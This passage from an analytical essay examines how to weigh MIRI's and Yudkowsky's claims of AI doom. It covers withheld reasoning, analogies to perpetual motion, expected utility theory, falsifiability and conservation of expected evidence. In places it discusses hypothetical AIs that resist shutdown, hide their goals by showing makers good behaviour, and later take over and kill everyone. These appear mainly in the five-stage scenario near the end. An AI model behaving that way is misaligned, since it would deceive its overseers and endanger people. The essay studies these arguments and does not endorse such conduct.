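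Finally, MIRI withheld some of its work. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, explained the reasons for a new policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research, under which MIRI would keep results private unless it decided to release them. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) also announced the policy. MIRI worried that research into how intelligence works could help someone build a dangerous AI sooner. Yudkowsky told Ngo that this created a dilemma, because sharing a true theory of how to build AGI does the world a disservice, while a false theory can't support a sound argument. He said he had specific ideas about how to reach AGI, which he would not disclose, that made him distrust a published estimate of the computation required, based on a comparison with the human brain.

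Yudkowsky also kept part of his plans secret. He thinks somebody would have to use the first powerful AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His public example was melting all GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He told Ngo that this was a stand-in for something easier to align, which he did not name. When Ngo asked how likely it was that some unexpected development would save humanity, Yudkowsky said he suspected he would not publish a number if he had one, but then conceded that it was under 10 per cent.

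Someone who believes that AGI would kill everyone has good reason not to publish instructions for building it. But the ideas Yudkowsky describes withholding are mostly about how to build AGI or what to do with it, and most of the argument that AGI would be deadly does not depend on those details. Where it does, outsiders cannot tell whether he is withholding a reason or has none, so they should give that part of the argument little weight. He could have shown the ideas privately to a critic both sides trusted.

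The four explanations are also in tension with each other. If the old essays contain the argument, then it can be written down, and secrecy can't be keeping the right exercises from readers if nobody has found them. All four could still be true of different parts of the view, and the parts that matter most for this dispute are the ones Yudkowsky says come from practice.

### How conservation of energy rejects a machine

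Yudkowsky often compares this practised understanding to a physicist's attitude to perpetual motion. One old design is a wheel with weights on hinged arms around its rim. The arms swing outwards on the way down and fold in on the way up. A weight further from the axle turns the wheel harder, so the inventor expects the descending side to keep the wheel turning for ever and proposes to run a mill with it.

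A physicist can reject the wheel without looking at the hinges. A weight of mass *m* gives up energy *mgh* when it falls through a height *h*, where *g* is the strength of gravity, and lifting it back takes *mgh* again. After a full turn every weight is back where it started, so gravity has supplied *mgh* − *mgh* = 0. The wheel has no source for the energy lost to friction or the energy the mill needs, so it will stop. Studying the hinges would also show that the arms bunch together on the rising side, where the greater number of weights makes up for their shorter reach.

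Adding springs or magnets would not help the inventor, because the argument does not depend on particular parts. To be taken seriously, the inventor has to address the law, for instance by showing that the wheel draws energy from changes in air pressure. A commenter on the Ngo debate made a similar point about heat engines. An engine running between a hot source at temperature *T*<sub>h</sub> and a cold one at *T*<sub>c</sub> can turn at most 1 − *T*<sub>c</sub>/*T*<sub>h</sub> of the heat into work, which is 40 per cent for 500 and 300 kelvin. If an engine seemed to beat this limit, the commenter would first suspect a hidden source of energy. Enough such engines, or a better theory that explained both the old results and the new, would change the commenter's mind. So a person can be confident enough in a principle to reject designs without seeing them and still be able to say what would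 overturn it.

Yudkowsky uses "deep knowledge" to mean knowledge of the causes that produce a pattern. Knowledge of the pattern alone is shallow, and it fails when the causes change. His example in 2008 was Moore's law, the long-running trend of rapid improvement in computer chips. Human engineers produced that trend, so it would be a mistake to assume the same trend would hold once much faster machine minds design the chips. Economists learned a similar lesson in the 1970s. Unemployment had tended to fall when inflation rose, but when the US Federal Reserve let inflation rise to exploit this, employers and workers came to expect inflation and the relationship shifted.

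Someone who understands a cause can often predict the direction of a change, or rule out some outcomes, without being able to give a figure. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he could perhaps say "things should speed up here" but not that a doubling time would halve. This fits his claim that endpoints can be easier to predict than the paths to them. Someone who asks him for numbers may therefore be asking for more precision than he ever claimed to have.

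It is harder to tell deep knowledge from a grand idea that merely feels deep. According to the December 2021 reconstruction, Yudkowsky's test is compression, meaning that a deep principle is short but lets you derive a great deal that you already knew without adding a special assumption for each case. Einstein is again the model, since he learned from the known laws of physics what a new law should look like and so had far fewer possibilities to search. But a commenter pointed out that Einstein also spent over a year on a mistaken approach, and that his failure to match the observed orbit of Mercury helped him abandon it. His principles narrowed the search, but he still needed an observation to show that he had gone wrong.

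### From engines to agents

Yudkowsky reasons about AI in much the same way. He thinks that to solve hard, unfamiliar problems, an AI must in some form search through possible actions, predict where each leads, and choose those that achieve the desired result. He argues that the same machinery would also work for acquiring money or preventing a shutdown. He compares it to a system trained only on red cars, which couldn't learn to drive them very well without also gaining the basic ability to drive blue ones.

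Yudkowsky can therefore reject a whole class of safety proposals before hearing how they work. One proposal is to build an AI good enough to do alignment research for us but too limited to be dangerous. In the log of his emails and chats with Shah, he likens such requests to asking for "nonwet water". He also accuses the optimists of being the vague ones. An AI that "just helps humans" seems powerful if you imagine it designing molecular factories, and safe if you imagine it giving a mathematician a hint. He argues that once you picture the factories concretely, with megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, you can see that no human could check what the instructions would do.

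This is a good objection to any plan that needs the AI to be both powerful and checkable. It is weaker against Ngo, who told Yudkowsky that he had no particular method in mind and that the problem's difficulty could fall anywhere in a broad range.

The comparison with physics fails in several ways. A physicist's objection to perpetual motion applies to every wheel anyone could build, but Yudkowsky says there is "very very little" that his model of intelligence rules out. He thinks people with his imagined textbook from the future could even write a superintelligence that believes two and two make five. His model also allowed that an AI might prove one very hard theorem from a huge store of memorised shallow patterns, without ever becoming dangerous. His claim is about which minds people will build first, using methods like today's. That claim needs a premise about what gradient descent tends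 to find, whereas the physicist's objection doesn't depend on how inventors come up with their wheels.

Yudkowsky also has to assume that nothing else will make the pattern matter less. He and Ngo discussed a case in which a similar assumption had failed. After the 2008 debate, AI advanced quickly because researchers trained networks on far more hardware, not because of recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky said his old argument was correct but did not address what turned out to matter. Ngo replied that forecasting from such an argument also assumes that nothing will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant, and that the forecast is wrong if this assumption is false. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a premise and said people should learn to state such things aloud, but he did not think the point gave much comfort. He thought it reasonable to suspect that another surprise would come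 before AGI, but he compared counting on a surprise with particular benefits to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matched.

He has a point about counting on good luck, but Ngo's argument doesn't require it. If a surprise could change how much the pattern matters, people should be less sure of a conclusion that depends on the pattern, even if they cannot say what the surprise will be.

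A third difference is that physicists can measure energy in joules and add up how much goes into a wheel and how much comes out. There is no agreed unit for how much outcome-seeking an AI has, or how much a task requires. Ngo thought an AI could have a little of the ability to plan its effects on the world, and that the amount might depend on its training. Yudkowsky replied that the underlying facilities mattered more than the amount, since making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would not have been much easier than making a hundred million. We can tell that this is true of vaccines because we know what a vaccine factory contains. Neither of them could say what the equivalent was for planning, so they had no way to settle who was right about a given AI.

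The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, another pessimist, uses a cruder version of the analogy that makes the gap easier to see. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public arguments about AI risk into numbered premises, lists among his premises that perpetual motion is physically impossible and that permanent control of a superintelligence is analogous to a "perpetual safety machine". All the doubt is about the analogy, which conservation of energy does nothing to support.

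Yudkowsky claims less certainty about AI than a physicist has about thermodynamics. "If this was a matter of thermodynamics, I wouldn't even be talking like this," he told Ngo. He would just say that the machine was impossible. On AI, he says that it sure looks a certain way and that people should stay on the lookout for a miracle. Readers who take the comparison to imply a physicist's certainty are therefore going further than he does. But he still put the chance of a rescue by miracle below 10 per cent, and the comparison cannot support that figure without the extra premises.

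Yudkowsky also tried to persuade Ngo without stating the theory. He argued that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will predictably imagine them to be more separate than they are, so Ngo should shift towards his view even before learning the details. Ngo answered that there is also a bias in the other direction, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, giving the example that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would assume that any mind able to see could also hear.

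When Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to this kind of argument, Ngo said that learning more about how humans pulled away from chimpanzees had made him agree with Yudkowsky less. Yudkowsky replied with more specifics, but admitted that he did not know how to make the abstract argument work for exactly what Ngo cared about. Not knowing the details is therefore no reason for an outsider to move towards MIRI's view unless MIRI also supplies some of them.

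### What expected utility theory predicted

The longest exchange about evidence concerned expected utility theory, which Yudkowsky treats as the exact version of what he loosely calls consequentialism. The theory describes an agent that gives each outcome *o* a number *u*(*o*) for how much it wants it. For each action *a*, it multiplies these numbers by the probability of each outcome and adds them up:

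EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

It then takes the action with the highest total. Apart from ties, an agent that chooses this way cannot go round in circles like the man with the fruit. To do so, it would have to score a banana above an apple, a cherry above a banana and an apple above a cherry, and no three numbers can be ordered that way.

Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky said the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because creatures that had evolved to run around the savanna also went to the moon. Ngo said he was asking about predictions people had made with the theory and then seen come true. Yudkowsky replied that there were few, because people had usually already reached the same conclusions through common sense. He gave the example of evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy sex.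 Without that theory, he said, one might just as well expect creatures that want to roll down hills, but nobody gives it credit for the prediction because everyone already knew the result.

Yudkowsky is right that facts people already knew can support a theory, but Ngo questioned whether people can tell what a theory implies once they know the answer. He said that when a theory fits past data beautifully, people often greatly overestimate how much the data favour it, and that advance predictions are about the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky objected that a theory seems to fit everything only when someone derives its predictions incorrectly. Ngo answered that this was the point in dispute. An outsider who can't follow the derivation can't tell whether Yudkowsky has done it correctly.

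Yudkowsky offered some predictions. One was that if a regulation stops someone from making money, that person will look for a way round it. Another was that an AI that becomes able to solve many novel problems will weigh outcomes by how much it values them and plans by how likely they are to work. The prediction about money described behaviour everyone already knew about. When Yudkowsky gave the one about AI, Ngo repeated that he was asking for successful predictions, and nobody in 2021 could check whether this one would succeed. Yudkowsky pointed out that there were only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, and people had already seen what both did. Ngo thought this made it stranger that a theory of intelligent agency had no successful predictions about either.

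In the comments on the published transcript, Yudkowsky argued that Ngo was asking the wrong kind of question. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and astronomers used it to predict where they would find Neptune. Probability theory is a body of valid reasoning, like arithmetic or calculus, and doesn't make such predictions by itself. Demanding that Newton show what valuable objects calculus had produced would have been confused. The sensible question was how anyone knew that the planets behaved as his particular equations described. Yudkowsky wrote that people should likewise ask how we know that real AI ends up close to the abstraction.

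This answers the demand that expected utility theory produce a success like the prediction of Neptune, but MIRI still has to show that the theory applies to trained AIs. Two drops of water can merge into one, and this doesn't make arithmetic wrong, because drops don't stay separate when combined. Likewise, the mathematics of expected utility can be correct, yet we may learn little from it about an AI that doesn't behave like the theory's ideal agent. People can collect evidence on whether trained AIs come close enough to that ideal.

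Ngo replied that he was stuck at an earlier stage, because he could not tell whether Yudkowsky's abstraction was precise enough to predict anything. He compared it with the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity, roughly that investors' beliefs about markets alter those markets. One can always say that some event fits that theory. In another comment, he said that expected utility is well defined in very limited artificial settings, and that applying it to everything else might be like applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money "flows".

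Another commenter then produced a class of predictions. A bacterium can often turn one substance into another and back again. Doing both at once would waste energy, so it should suppress whichever reaction it does not need. The commenter extended this to whole networks of reactions, predicting that at any given time one should be able to assign a value to every substance in the cell, including the molecules that carry energy, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

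In the two-substance case, suppose that turning B back into A uses energy E. For the cell to run the reaction from A to B, B must be worth at least as much as A, and for it to run the reverse, A must be worth at least as much as B and E together. Both can be true only if E is worth nothing. Energy is worth something to a cell that is short of it, so such a cell can't run both reactions. In a large network, the same reasoning would rule out combinations of reactions that nobody would notice by eye.

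The commenter counted this as an advance prediction because they had seen no experimental results on it. They expected exceptions, since a cell cannot easily stop reactions that happen on their own, and cells sometimes use energy to send signals. But biologists who investigated an exception should find that the cell was doing something useful with the energy. If they found nothing, the commenter said, that would count very heavily against the theory.

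This was the best answer Ngo received. It specifies what to measure and which result would count against the theory. But it is a prediction about bacteria, which natural selection has been making less wasteful for billions of years. A cell could follow the rule perfectly without having any plans. Confirming the prediction would show that the mathematics describes some heavily optimised systems well, but MIRI would still need evidence that training produces AIs that pursue outcomes in the wider world.

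### "Trust me"

One reader thought Yudkowsky's whole side of the argument amounted to "Trust me". In this reader's view, Yudkowsky was saying that he had done the homework, that the others had not, and that he could not tell them what it was. The reader objected that science "just is publishing the homework so people can poke holes in it", and that if Einstein had announced the conclusions of relativity without his reasoning, physicists would have been right to change their minds only slightly.

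The December 2021 reconstruction answered that people could check deep knowledge with some effort. They would need to find out which successful ideas Yudkowsky's principle is supposed to compress, try to derive those ideas from it, and then see whether it ruled out much when applied to new problems. This is a reasonable test. But the reconstruction deliberately explains deep knowledge in general without examining any particular piece of it, so it does not carry out the test for AI. The prediction about bacteria was the closest anyone in these discussions came to doing so.

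Some of Yudkowsky's defenders thought asking for predictions was a way to avoid the argument. One said a critic should name a specific way AI differs from the systems the theory fits, and show that the difference undermines the conclusion. Ngo thought this misplaced the burden of proof, because people have also proposed deep links between AGI and capitalism, and between intelligence and ethics, and nobody has to accept such claims just because they can't refute them. Another commenter, who shared many of Yudkowsky's intuitions, did name a difference. Some humans help others and accept correction without focusing much on their own goals, and the commenter suggested that this disposition may be natural and that training could perhaps produce it too.

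The same commenter thought that someone with Yudkowsky's record should trust strong intuitions of this kind. Ngo agreed, and said he was asking what outsiders should believe when they lack the time to absorb those intuitions. Yudkowsky had pointed out to him that the best political forecasters do well without a clearly stated theory. But outsiders trust those forecasters because someone has scored their forecasts, and Ngo had asked Yudkowsky for a record of that kind, among other things.

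### Later attempts to state the case

In the same comment about gravity and probability, Yudkowsky wrote that explaining how to judge such ideas would take a series of posts he had no time to write. The reconstruction's author urged him to find the time. Ngo was less keen, saying that Yudkowsky had already written a great deal about how to think and far less about the details of AI safety, and that people would learn more from seeing him correct specific mistakes.

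Other researchers with similar instincts have been more explicit. One, in a later LessWrong review of Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, divided the field into "Prosers" and "Poets". Prosers, such as Christiano, expect gradual progress and want to experiment on existing systems, while Poets expect sudden jumps and want a theory first. The reviewer, a self-described Poet, counted Yudkowsky as one too, but Yudkowsky objected that he did not believe anyone could solve the problem on paper either. He thinks humanity should stop and make people more intelligent before trying again. When someone asked how those people would solve it, he said he had guesses, but that any group that still needed his hints should "wait and augment harder", a reply another reader found coy.

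The review gives a reason for pessimism that needs no special intuition. An oversight by a rocket's designers is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it more fuel-efficient. A good future is similarly a narrow target, so what we don't know about AI should mostly count as bad news. This argument is explicit enough for people to dispute, for instance by asking whether the target really is narrow.

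The reviewer also made a mathematical case for a sudden takeoff. Christiano had described AI progress with the equation d*x*/d*t* = *x*², where *x* is the level of ability. Growth speeds up as ability rises, and the curve stays smooth until it goes to infinity at a definite date. The reviewer suggested that AI designed specifically to improve itself might follow a similar curve that starts lower and rises more steeply. If the second curve overtakes the first when the first has ten years left to run, and grows four times as fast from the same level, the growth rate quadruples at the crossing while ability itself stays continuous. People who had planned for ten more years would then have only two and a half. A critic can ask for evidence that the second curve exists. The reviewer agreed with Christiano that Yudkowsky makes many confident claims with only vague arguments, and was more optimistic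 than Yudkowsky overall.

MIRI's most complete attempts to write down its reasoning came in 2025, with *The Problem* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement answers common questions and objections chapter by chapter, which is sensible because readers get stuck in different places. Outsiders have also been able to break the book's argument into separate claims. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) states the book's thesis as the claim that building superintelligence with current techniques causes a catastrophe for civilisation, and divides it into four subclaims that must all be true. It divides one of these, that current techniques can reach superintelligence, into the claims that ability keeps growing with computing power and data and that no barrier stops the approach short.

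The charge that MIRI has not written down its reasons is no longer fair. A reader can find the main premises and dispute them one at a time. But the paper calls its breakdown "one interpretation", so the reader still has to piece together some of the argument.

The complaint still holds for MIRI's degree of confidence. If the conclusion needs all four subclaims, each must have a probability of about 97 per cent given the others for the conclusion to reach 90 per cent. A chapter can show that a premise is plausible, or even likely, without showing that it is that probable. The book is for general readers, and neither it nor *The Problem* gives a way to measure how much dangerous planning a particular AI does, or how much a useful task requires. Ngo and Yudkowsky could not settle that in 2021, and Yudkowsky's unwritten exercises were meant to teach people to see it.

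## Whether a theory that predicts little before the end can be believed

In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, published on 29 May 2024, MIRI said it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Barnett replied in the comments that he believed several people at MIRI put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80 per cent unless the world paused. His own estimate was below 20 per cent. He found it hard to tell exactly what MIRI was arguing because it relied on analogies and metaphors, and he thought it premature to shut down a whole field on that basis.

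His main charge was that MIRI's researchers rarely offered new predictions about the world before doom, which made their theory "appear unfalsifiable". He argued that a model of reality that supports "sweeping claims with high confidence" should almost certainly also yield such predictions, so that other people could test it.

In Barnett's summary of the theory, developers at some point build a single, unified agent with long-term values of its own, which it can lie about without being caught. It rapidly improves until it can do almost anything physically possible. Its values bear almost no relation to the ones its makers tried to instil, so it takes over and kills everyone. A former MIRI researcher accepted this as a quick summary, but said that many of its claims could change completely and the outcome would still be bad. Having more routes to disaster makes disaster more likely, but it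 also makes the theory harder to test, because an observation that rules out one route leaves the others open.

### Popper's test and its limits

The word "unfalsifiable" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, philosophers were again worrying about David Hume's argument that nobody can justify reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones without circular reasoning. Popper concluded that science had to do without such inferences. On his account, a scientist proposes a conjecture, derives a prediction from it, and drops the conjecture if the prediction fails. A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and Popper counted only falsifiable theories as science. For example, "All electrons have spin one half" is falsifiable because a single electron with a different spin would refute it.

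Philosophers of science no longer treat falsifiability as a complete test. Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, points out that bad theories pass it easily. The flat-Earth theory of the nineteenth century implied that the southern tips of Africa and South America were enormously far apart, which any sailor could check. Good theories can also fail it. For most of its history, atomic theory was about objects supposedly too small for anyone to detect. Norton thinks we should judge a theory by how strongly all the evidence supports it, which takes far more work.

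Popper also held that a theory which survives its tests has merely passed them so far. As the philosopher Wesley Salmon objected, this gives nobody a reason to rely on its future predictions. This weakness matters for AI because a government deciding whether to stop AI development needs a view about what will happen, and Popper's test can't justify either side's forecast.

Norton still thinks unfalsifiability is a useful sign that something is wrong with a theory. The theory may be so disconnected from experience that no evidence can bear on it. Or evidence may have already refuted it and its supporters have made up excuses, as when a physicist proposed in 1911 that dowsers find water by clairvoyance. In his comment, Barnett mostly alleges the first problem. To show the second, he would need cases in which MIRI made a prediction, saw it fail and explained the failure away.

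Barnett's demand for "novel" predictions is older than Popper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, critics in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries complained that people could always adjust a hypothesis about unobservable things to fit the data. John Herschel and William Whewell answered that a hypothesis earned more credit if it also predicted something nobody had yet seen. Barnett can therefore keep his complaint without relying on Popper's definition of science. He only needs the weaker principle that anyone who knows enough to foresee the end will usually know enough to foresee something that happens before it.

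### Endpoints and paths

Yudkowsky answers such complaints by saying that endpoints can be easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett called this "a cop-out", since forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they reach. Others in the thread defended Yudkowsky's claim with examples.

One example was a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. The chance that it survives for *t* minutes is (1/2)<sup>*t*</sup>, which is 50 per cent after one minute and about one in 10<sup>18</sup> after an hour. Nobody can predict the moment it will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed by the end of the hour. So an endpoint can be much more certain than the path to it. Barnett granted this for a similar example from chemistry, where the stable products of a reaction are often easier to predict than the intermediate stages.

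But physicists know the half-life because they have counted decays in other samples. The theory that makes them sure about this atom also implies that about half of a million similar atoms will decay in the next minute, which a doubter can check by counting. Barnett made a similar point about chemistry, where strong theory and evidence show that reactions reach equilibrium. He had seen no comparable argument that the world after AGI would reach a particular state by any route, let alone one in which every human was dead.

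MIRI's favourite example is chess. A person can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but can predict that it will win. Barnett thought this left out everything in dispute. The analogy assumes that the AI wants to win, and that all humans are on one side and all AIs on the other, with one side's gain being the other's loss. It also leaves open whether "winning" means getting more resources than us or killing everyone. The rules of chess settle all of this. Our confidence in Stockfish also comes from the many games it has already played.

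One commenter said that we can reasonably predict the climate in 2100 without being able to predict the weather two months from now. Barnett replied that this compares an average with a single day. The analogy would support Yudkowsky only if the climate of 2040 were harder to predict than the climate of 2100. The commenter then described a case where something like this might be true. If scientists expected the Gulf Stream to collapse before 2095, most likely around the middle of the century, they could be nearly sure that it would be gone in 2100 but quite unsure about 2040. MIRI's forecast could be similar, with a transition that is bound to come at an unknown date.

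Another commenter gave the rejoinder that I find it hardest for MIRI to answer—

that knowing the end rarely lets anyone predict everything in between, but usually lets them predict something. An astronomer who foresees an asteroid impact may have no idea what colour the asteroid is, but can say where in the sky it will be next month. People who expected COVID to infect millions within five months also had figures for two months. Climate scientists who forecast 2100 have forecasts for 2040 and 2070.

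One of the more pessimistic commenters did offer a prediction of this kind. Their model implied that a fairly safe AI, able to do many office jobs, would probably arrive before the deadly one. They doubted that being right would make anyone take their fears more seriously, and the doubt was reasonable, because people who expect AI to go well predict the same thing. The asteroid's position convinces doubters because nobody without the theory would expect a moving light at that spot, and MIRI likewise needs a prediction that its rivals would not also make.

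### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who describes his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, thought Barnett was misusing the concept of falsifiability, which he argued is a relation between two theories. If MIRI's view and a rival theory predict the same things until late, no earlier observation can favour either, so the two are equally untestable. Rejecting MIRI's view as unfalsifiable while keeping the rival would then be a mistake. He thought someone who prefers the rival should instead say that they found it more plausible to begin with, and that they expect nothing to change their mind before it is basically too late.

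On this account, whether MIRI has made testable predictions depends on whose view its own is compared with. Kokotajlo said, roughly, that MIRI predicted AGI was coming and would kill everyone, while everyone else said it was not coming. As evidence accumulated, everyone else agreed that it was coming, but denied that it would kill everyone and called MIRI's view unfalsifiable. MIRI's view did make a risky prediction that distinguished it from the view that AGI was centuries away, but not from the view of Christiano, who also expected wildly superhuman AI. Another commenter compared MIRI to the physicists who were right that the Higgs boson existed but wrong about supersymmetry, a further theory that many of them also expected to be true.

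Martin Randall, another participant, objected that falsifiability is not symmetric, because observation within a given period may be able to refute a theory but not its opposite. He compared the theory that Jesus will come again with the theory that he will not. If Jesus comes tomorrow, the second theory is false, but if he doesn't, Randall said, both theories survive.

Kokotajlo answered that anyone who believes in a second coming must give some small probability to its happening tomorrow. Each day without it is therefore slight evidence against the belief, and this evidence accumulates. If the believer gives each day a chance of one in 10,000, one day without it multiplies the odds that the belief is true by 0.9999, but 10,000 such days, or about 27 years, multiply them by about 0.37.

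Randall was right about the ordinary definition of falsifiability. Norton gives an example in the spirit of the philosopher Carl Hempel: "all electrons have spin one half" is falsifiable, but its denial, "there exists an electron that does not", is not, since nobody can check every electron. Kokotajlo was describing whether evidence can shift our relative confidence in two theories, which is more useful for deciding what to believe. But his answer works only if the theory assigns some probability to particular dates. If a believer says only that Jesus will come at the end of history, the years that pass before then are not evidence against the belief. Likewise, if MIRI's claim is that superintelligence will kill everyone whenever it arrives, the years before it arrives do not count against the claim.

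Randall also drew claims from MIRI's first blog post, published in 2007, including that an AI can make money, be charismatic or prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He thought the claims had aged very well but had been unfalsifiable, because one AI without charisma would not have shown that no AI could have it. Claims about what AI can do are easy to confirm and hard to refute, so their success is little evidence that their author risked being wrong.

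In the thread, Kokotajlo asked Barnett whether he would make the same complaints about Kokotajlo's views. Barnett said he would not call them unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had often made detailed predictions about the next several years. So someone can hold a view close to MIRI's and still make forecasts that others can check. This weakens the excuse that the subject doesn't allow such forecasts, though Kokotajlo's may depend on beliefs about AI progress that MIRI doesn't share.

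### Growing more pessimistic on the evidence

Turner made a different argument in the same thread, starting from the observation that MIRI's staff seemed to have become more confident over the years. If evidence caused this, they must have seen something that was more likely if they were right than if they were wrong. They could then have seen evidence that lowered their confidence instead, so the view "was falsifiable this whole time". Yet in Turner's experience, MIRI's sympathisers deny this.

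The rule he relied on is one that Yudkowsky himself had taught. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) begins with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. If a woman had led a bad life, that proved her guilt. If she had led a good one, that proved it too, because witches take care to seem virtuous. Probability theory forbids this. If H is a hypothesis and E a possible observation, then

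P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

P(H|E) is the probability of H given that one has observed E. Under the equation, today's confidence is the average of the confidence one would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is, so if one result would raise confidence, the other must lower it.

Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident in MIRI's view. They think the next generation of AI systems is 90 per cent likely to behave well if MIRI is right, since a dangerous AI may behave well while it is weak, and 95 per cent likely to behave well if MIRI is wrong. The overall chance of good behaviour is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.91. If the systems behave well, confidence in MIRI's view falls to 0.72/0.91, or about 0.79. If they do not, it rises to 0.08/0.09, or about 0.89. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09, is the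 original 0.8.

A pessimist who treats bad behaviour as confirmation must therefore count good behaviour as at least some evidence of safety, though it can consistently be very weak evidence. Anyone whose estimate would have risen to 0.89 after bad behaviour has to lower it after good behaviour, even if only to 0.79.

The rule is more demanding for someone who grew much more pessimistic on seeing new AI systems. Suppose a person put the chance of disaster at 50 per cent and the chance of an impressive new system at 60 per cent, then raised the chance of disaster to 80 per cent when the system appeared. For the weighted average of the two possible estimates to be 50 per cent, they would have had to fall to 5 per cent if it had not appeared. Such a person held a highly testable view and ought to be able to say so.

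They may also have learned less about the disputed question than it seems. The chance of doom by some date is the chance that AGI arrives by then multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if it does. Someone who puts these at 50 and 80 per cent puts the chance of doom at 40 per cent. If they see a new system and raise the first figure to 90 per cent, the chance of doom rises to 72 per cent, although their opinion of how dangerous AGI is has not changed. Barnett and Christiano could accept the same news about timing without agreeing any more with MIRI about the danger.

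One of Turner's critics, who worked on a heavily empirical team at an AI laboratory, made the good point that a mathematician can learn something from one day to the next without observing anything about the world. Reasoning can change people's beliefs because, unlike the ideal reasoner Turner's equation describes, they don't see all the consequences of what they already know. MIRI's staff might have become gloomier by working through more alignment proposals and seeing why each failed.

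This reply explains how the change of mind could be reasonable, but it again raises Christiano's demand that Yudkowsky show other people the arguments. A person also can't know beforehand that further thought will make them more pessimistic, because they would then have reason to become more pessimistic right away.

Another commenter said their mind had changed over time as they watched people keep giving invalid reasons for their beliefs about alignment and noticed more flaws in other people's hopes. They therefore predicted that there would still be no clear theory of alignment, and that the field would keep reaching consensus without reasoning solid enough to justify it. These predictions can be checked, but they are mostly about researchers. An optimist who thinks developers can make AI safe by trial and error would also expect no clear theory.

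The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has applied the same rule to people who dismiss the danger. Someone who puts the chance of AI doom at 1 per cent should think it less than 50 per cent likely that they will ever raise that estimate to 2 per cent, and less than 10 per cent likely that they will ever raise it to 10 per cent. People should generally expect evidence to move them towards the truth, so a sceptic's steadily growing worry is a warning sign that needs explaining. The rule is less awkward for someone already at 90 per cent, who should expect many small increases balanced by a small chance of a large drop. Such a person can grow steadily gloomier without breaking the rule, provided they can say what would have caused the drop.

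### The fraudster who always paid

Two months before Barnett's comment, Yudkowsky had attacked the demand for this kind of evidence in a dialogue, *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024). In it, a spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated says that everyone who invested with Bernie Bankman got back 144 per cent of their money after two years, and calls it pure empiricism to predict that the next investors will too. An epistemologist suspects that Bankman is paying old investors with new investors' money. The spokesperson dismisses this as elaborate theorising about things nobody has observed.

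The epistemologist replies that both predictions need a theory. People have observed only the past payouts, not the next ones or a rule that past payouts lead to future ones. They can't directly observe whether Bankman is honest or dishonest, and a dishonest man has good reason to pay early investors, since it attracts more money. The observations therefore fit both stories, and choosing between them requires asking what sort of world we live in.

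When the epistemologist admits that the scheme might last another two years, the spokesperson objects that the suspicion is unfalsifiable, while the promise of 144 per cent is bold and clear. The epistemologist replies that if you say a coin always lands heads and I say it is fair, one toss might refute you and can't refute me, but that is no reason to assume that every coin is biased. Similar reasoning applies to someone running blindly towards a cliff. We may not know whether they will be dead in five seconds, but this does not make it more scientific to believe that they will fly.

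The coin example shows that a theory that is easier to refute isn't necessarily more probable. This is a sound objection to anyone who infers that MIRI is wrong because its view is hard to test. But evidence can count against a theory without refuting it. Ten heads in a row would not refute the theory that the coin is fair, but they would raise the odds that it always lands heads, relative to its being fair, by a factor of 1,024.

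The epistemologist's theory that Bankman is a fraud can also be tested, though slowly, because each round of payouts is evidence against it. Suppose a fraud has a 50 per cent chance of lasting through each two-year round, while an honest investor would certainly pay. If you are 90 per cent sure that Bankman is a fraud, one more round of payouts cuts the odds of fraud from nine to one to 4.5 to one, or 82 per cent. After five rounds, your confidence should be down to 22 per cent.

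Yudkowsky then applies the story to AI. One character imagines five stages. At the first, AIs are too simple for their good behaviour to hide anything. At the second, they talk confusedly about wiping out humanity, and companies train them to stop. At the third, they have more coherent goals, which training can still partly remove. At the fourth, they know what their makers want to see and show them that. At the fifth, they calculate that they would win, and they kill everyone. If an AI at the fourth stage is certain to behave well whether or not it is friendly, no amount of good behaviour changes the odds that it is friendly. The conclusion then depends on how likely one thought the fourth stage was to begin with.

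The epistemologist has excellent grounds for suspecting Bankman, because it is very hard to earn 20 per cent every year and investors have met many frauds. Several readers pointed out that this knowledge is itself empirical. One noted that people who offer such lucrative deals have usually turned out to be cheats. Another answered that someone still needs some theory to decide whether to compare Bankman with his own past or with other people who made similar offers. That is true, but the choice is easy for Ponzi schemes. It is harder for AI, because nobody has seen a superintelligence and the experts disagree about what to compare it with.

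Readers also disputed whether anyone argues like the spokesperson. One reviewer looked for examples and found none. Someone suggested *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), but the reviewer replied that it derives predictions from MIRI's theory and compares them with evidence, which the spokesperson refuses to do. The dialogue is a good answer to people who think AI must be safe because it hasn't killed us yet. But in his 2024 complaint, Barnett was asking MIRI for more predictions, and the epistemologist's advice to argue about how the world probably is gives him no reason to stop.

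### Whether science could detect the danger

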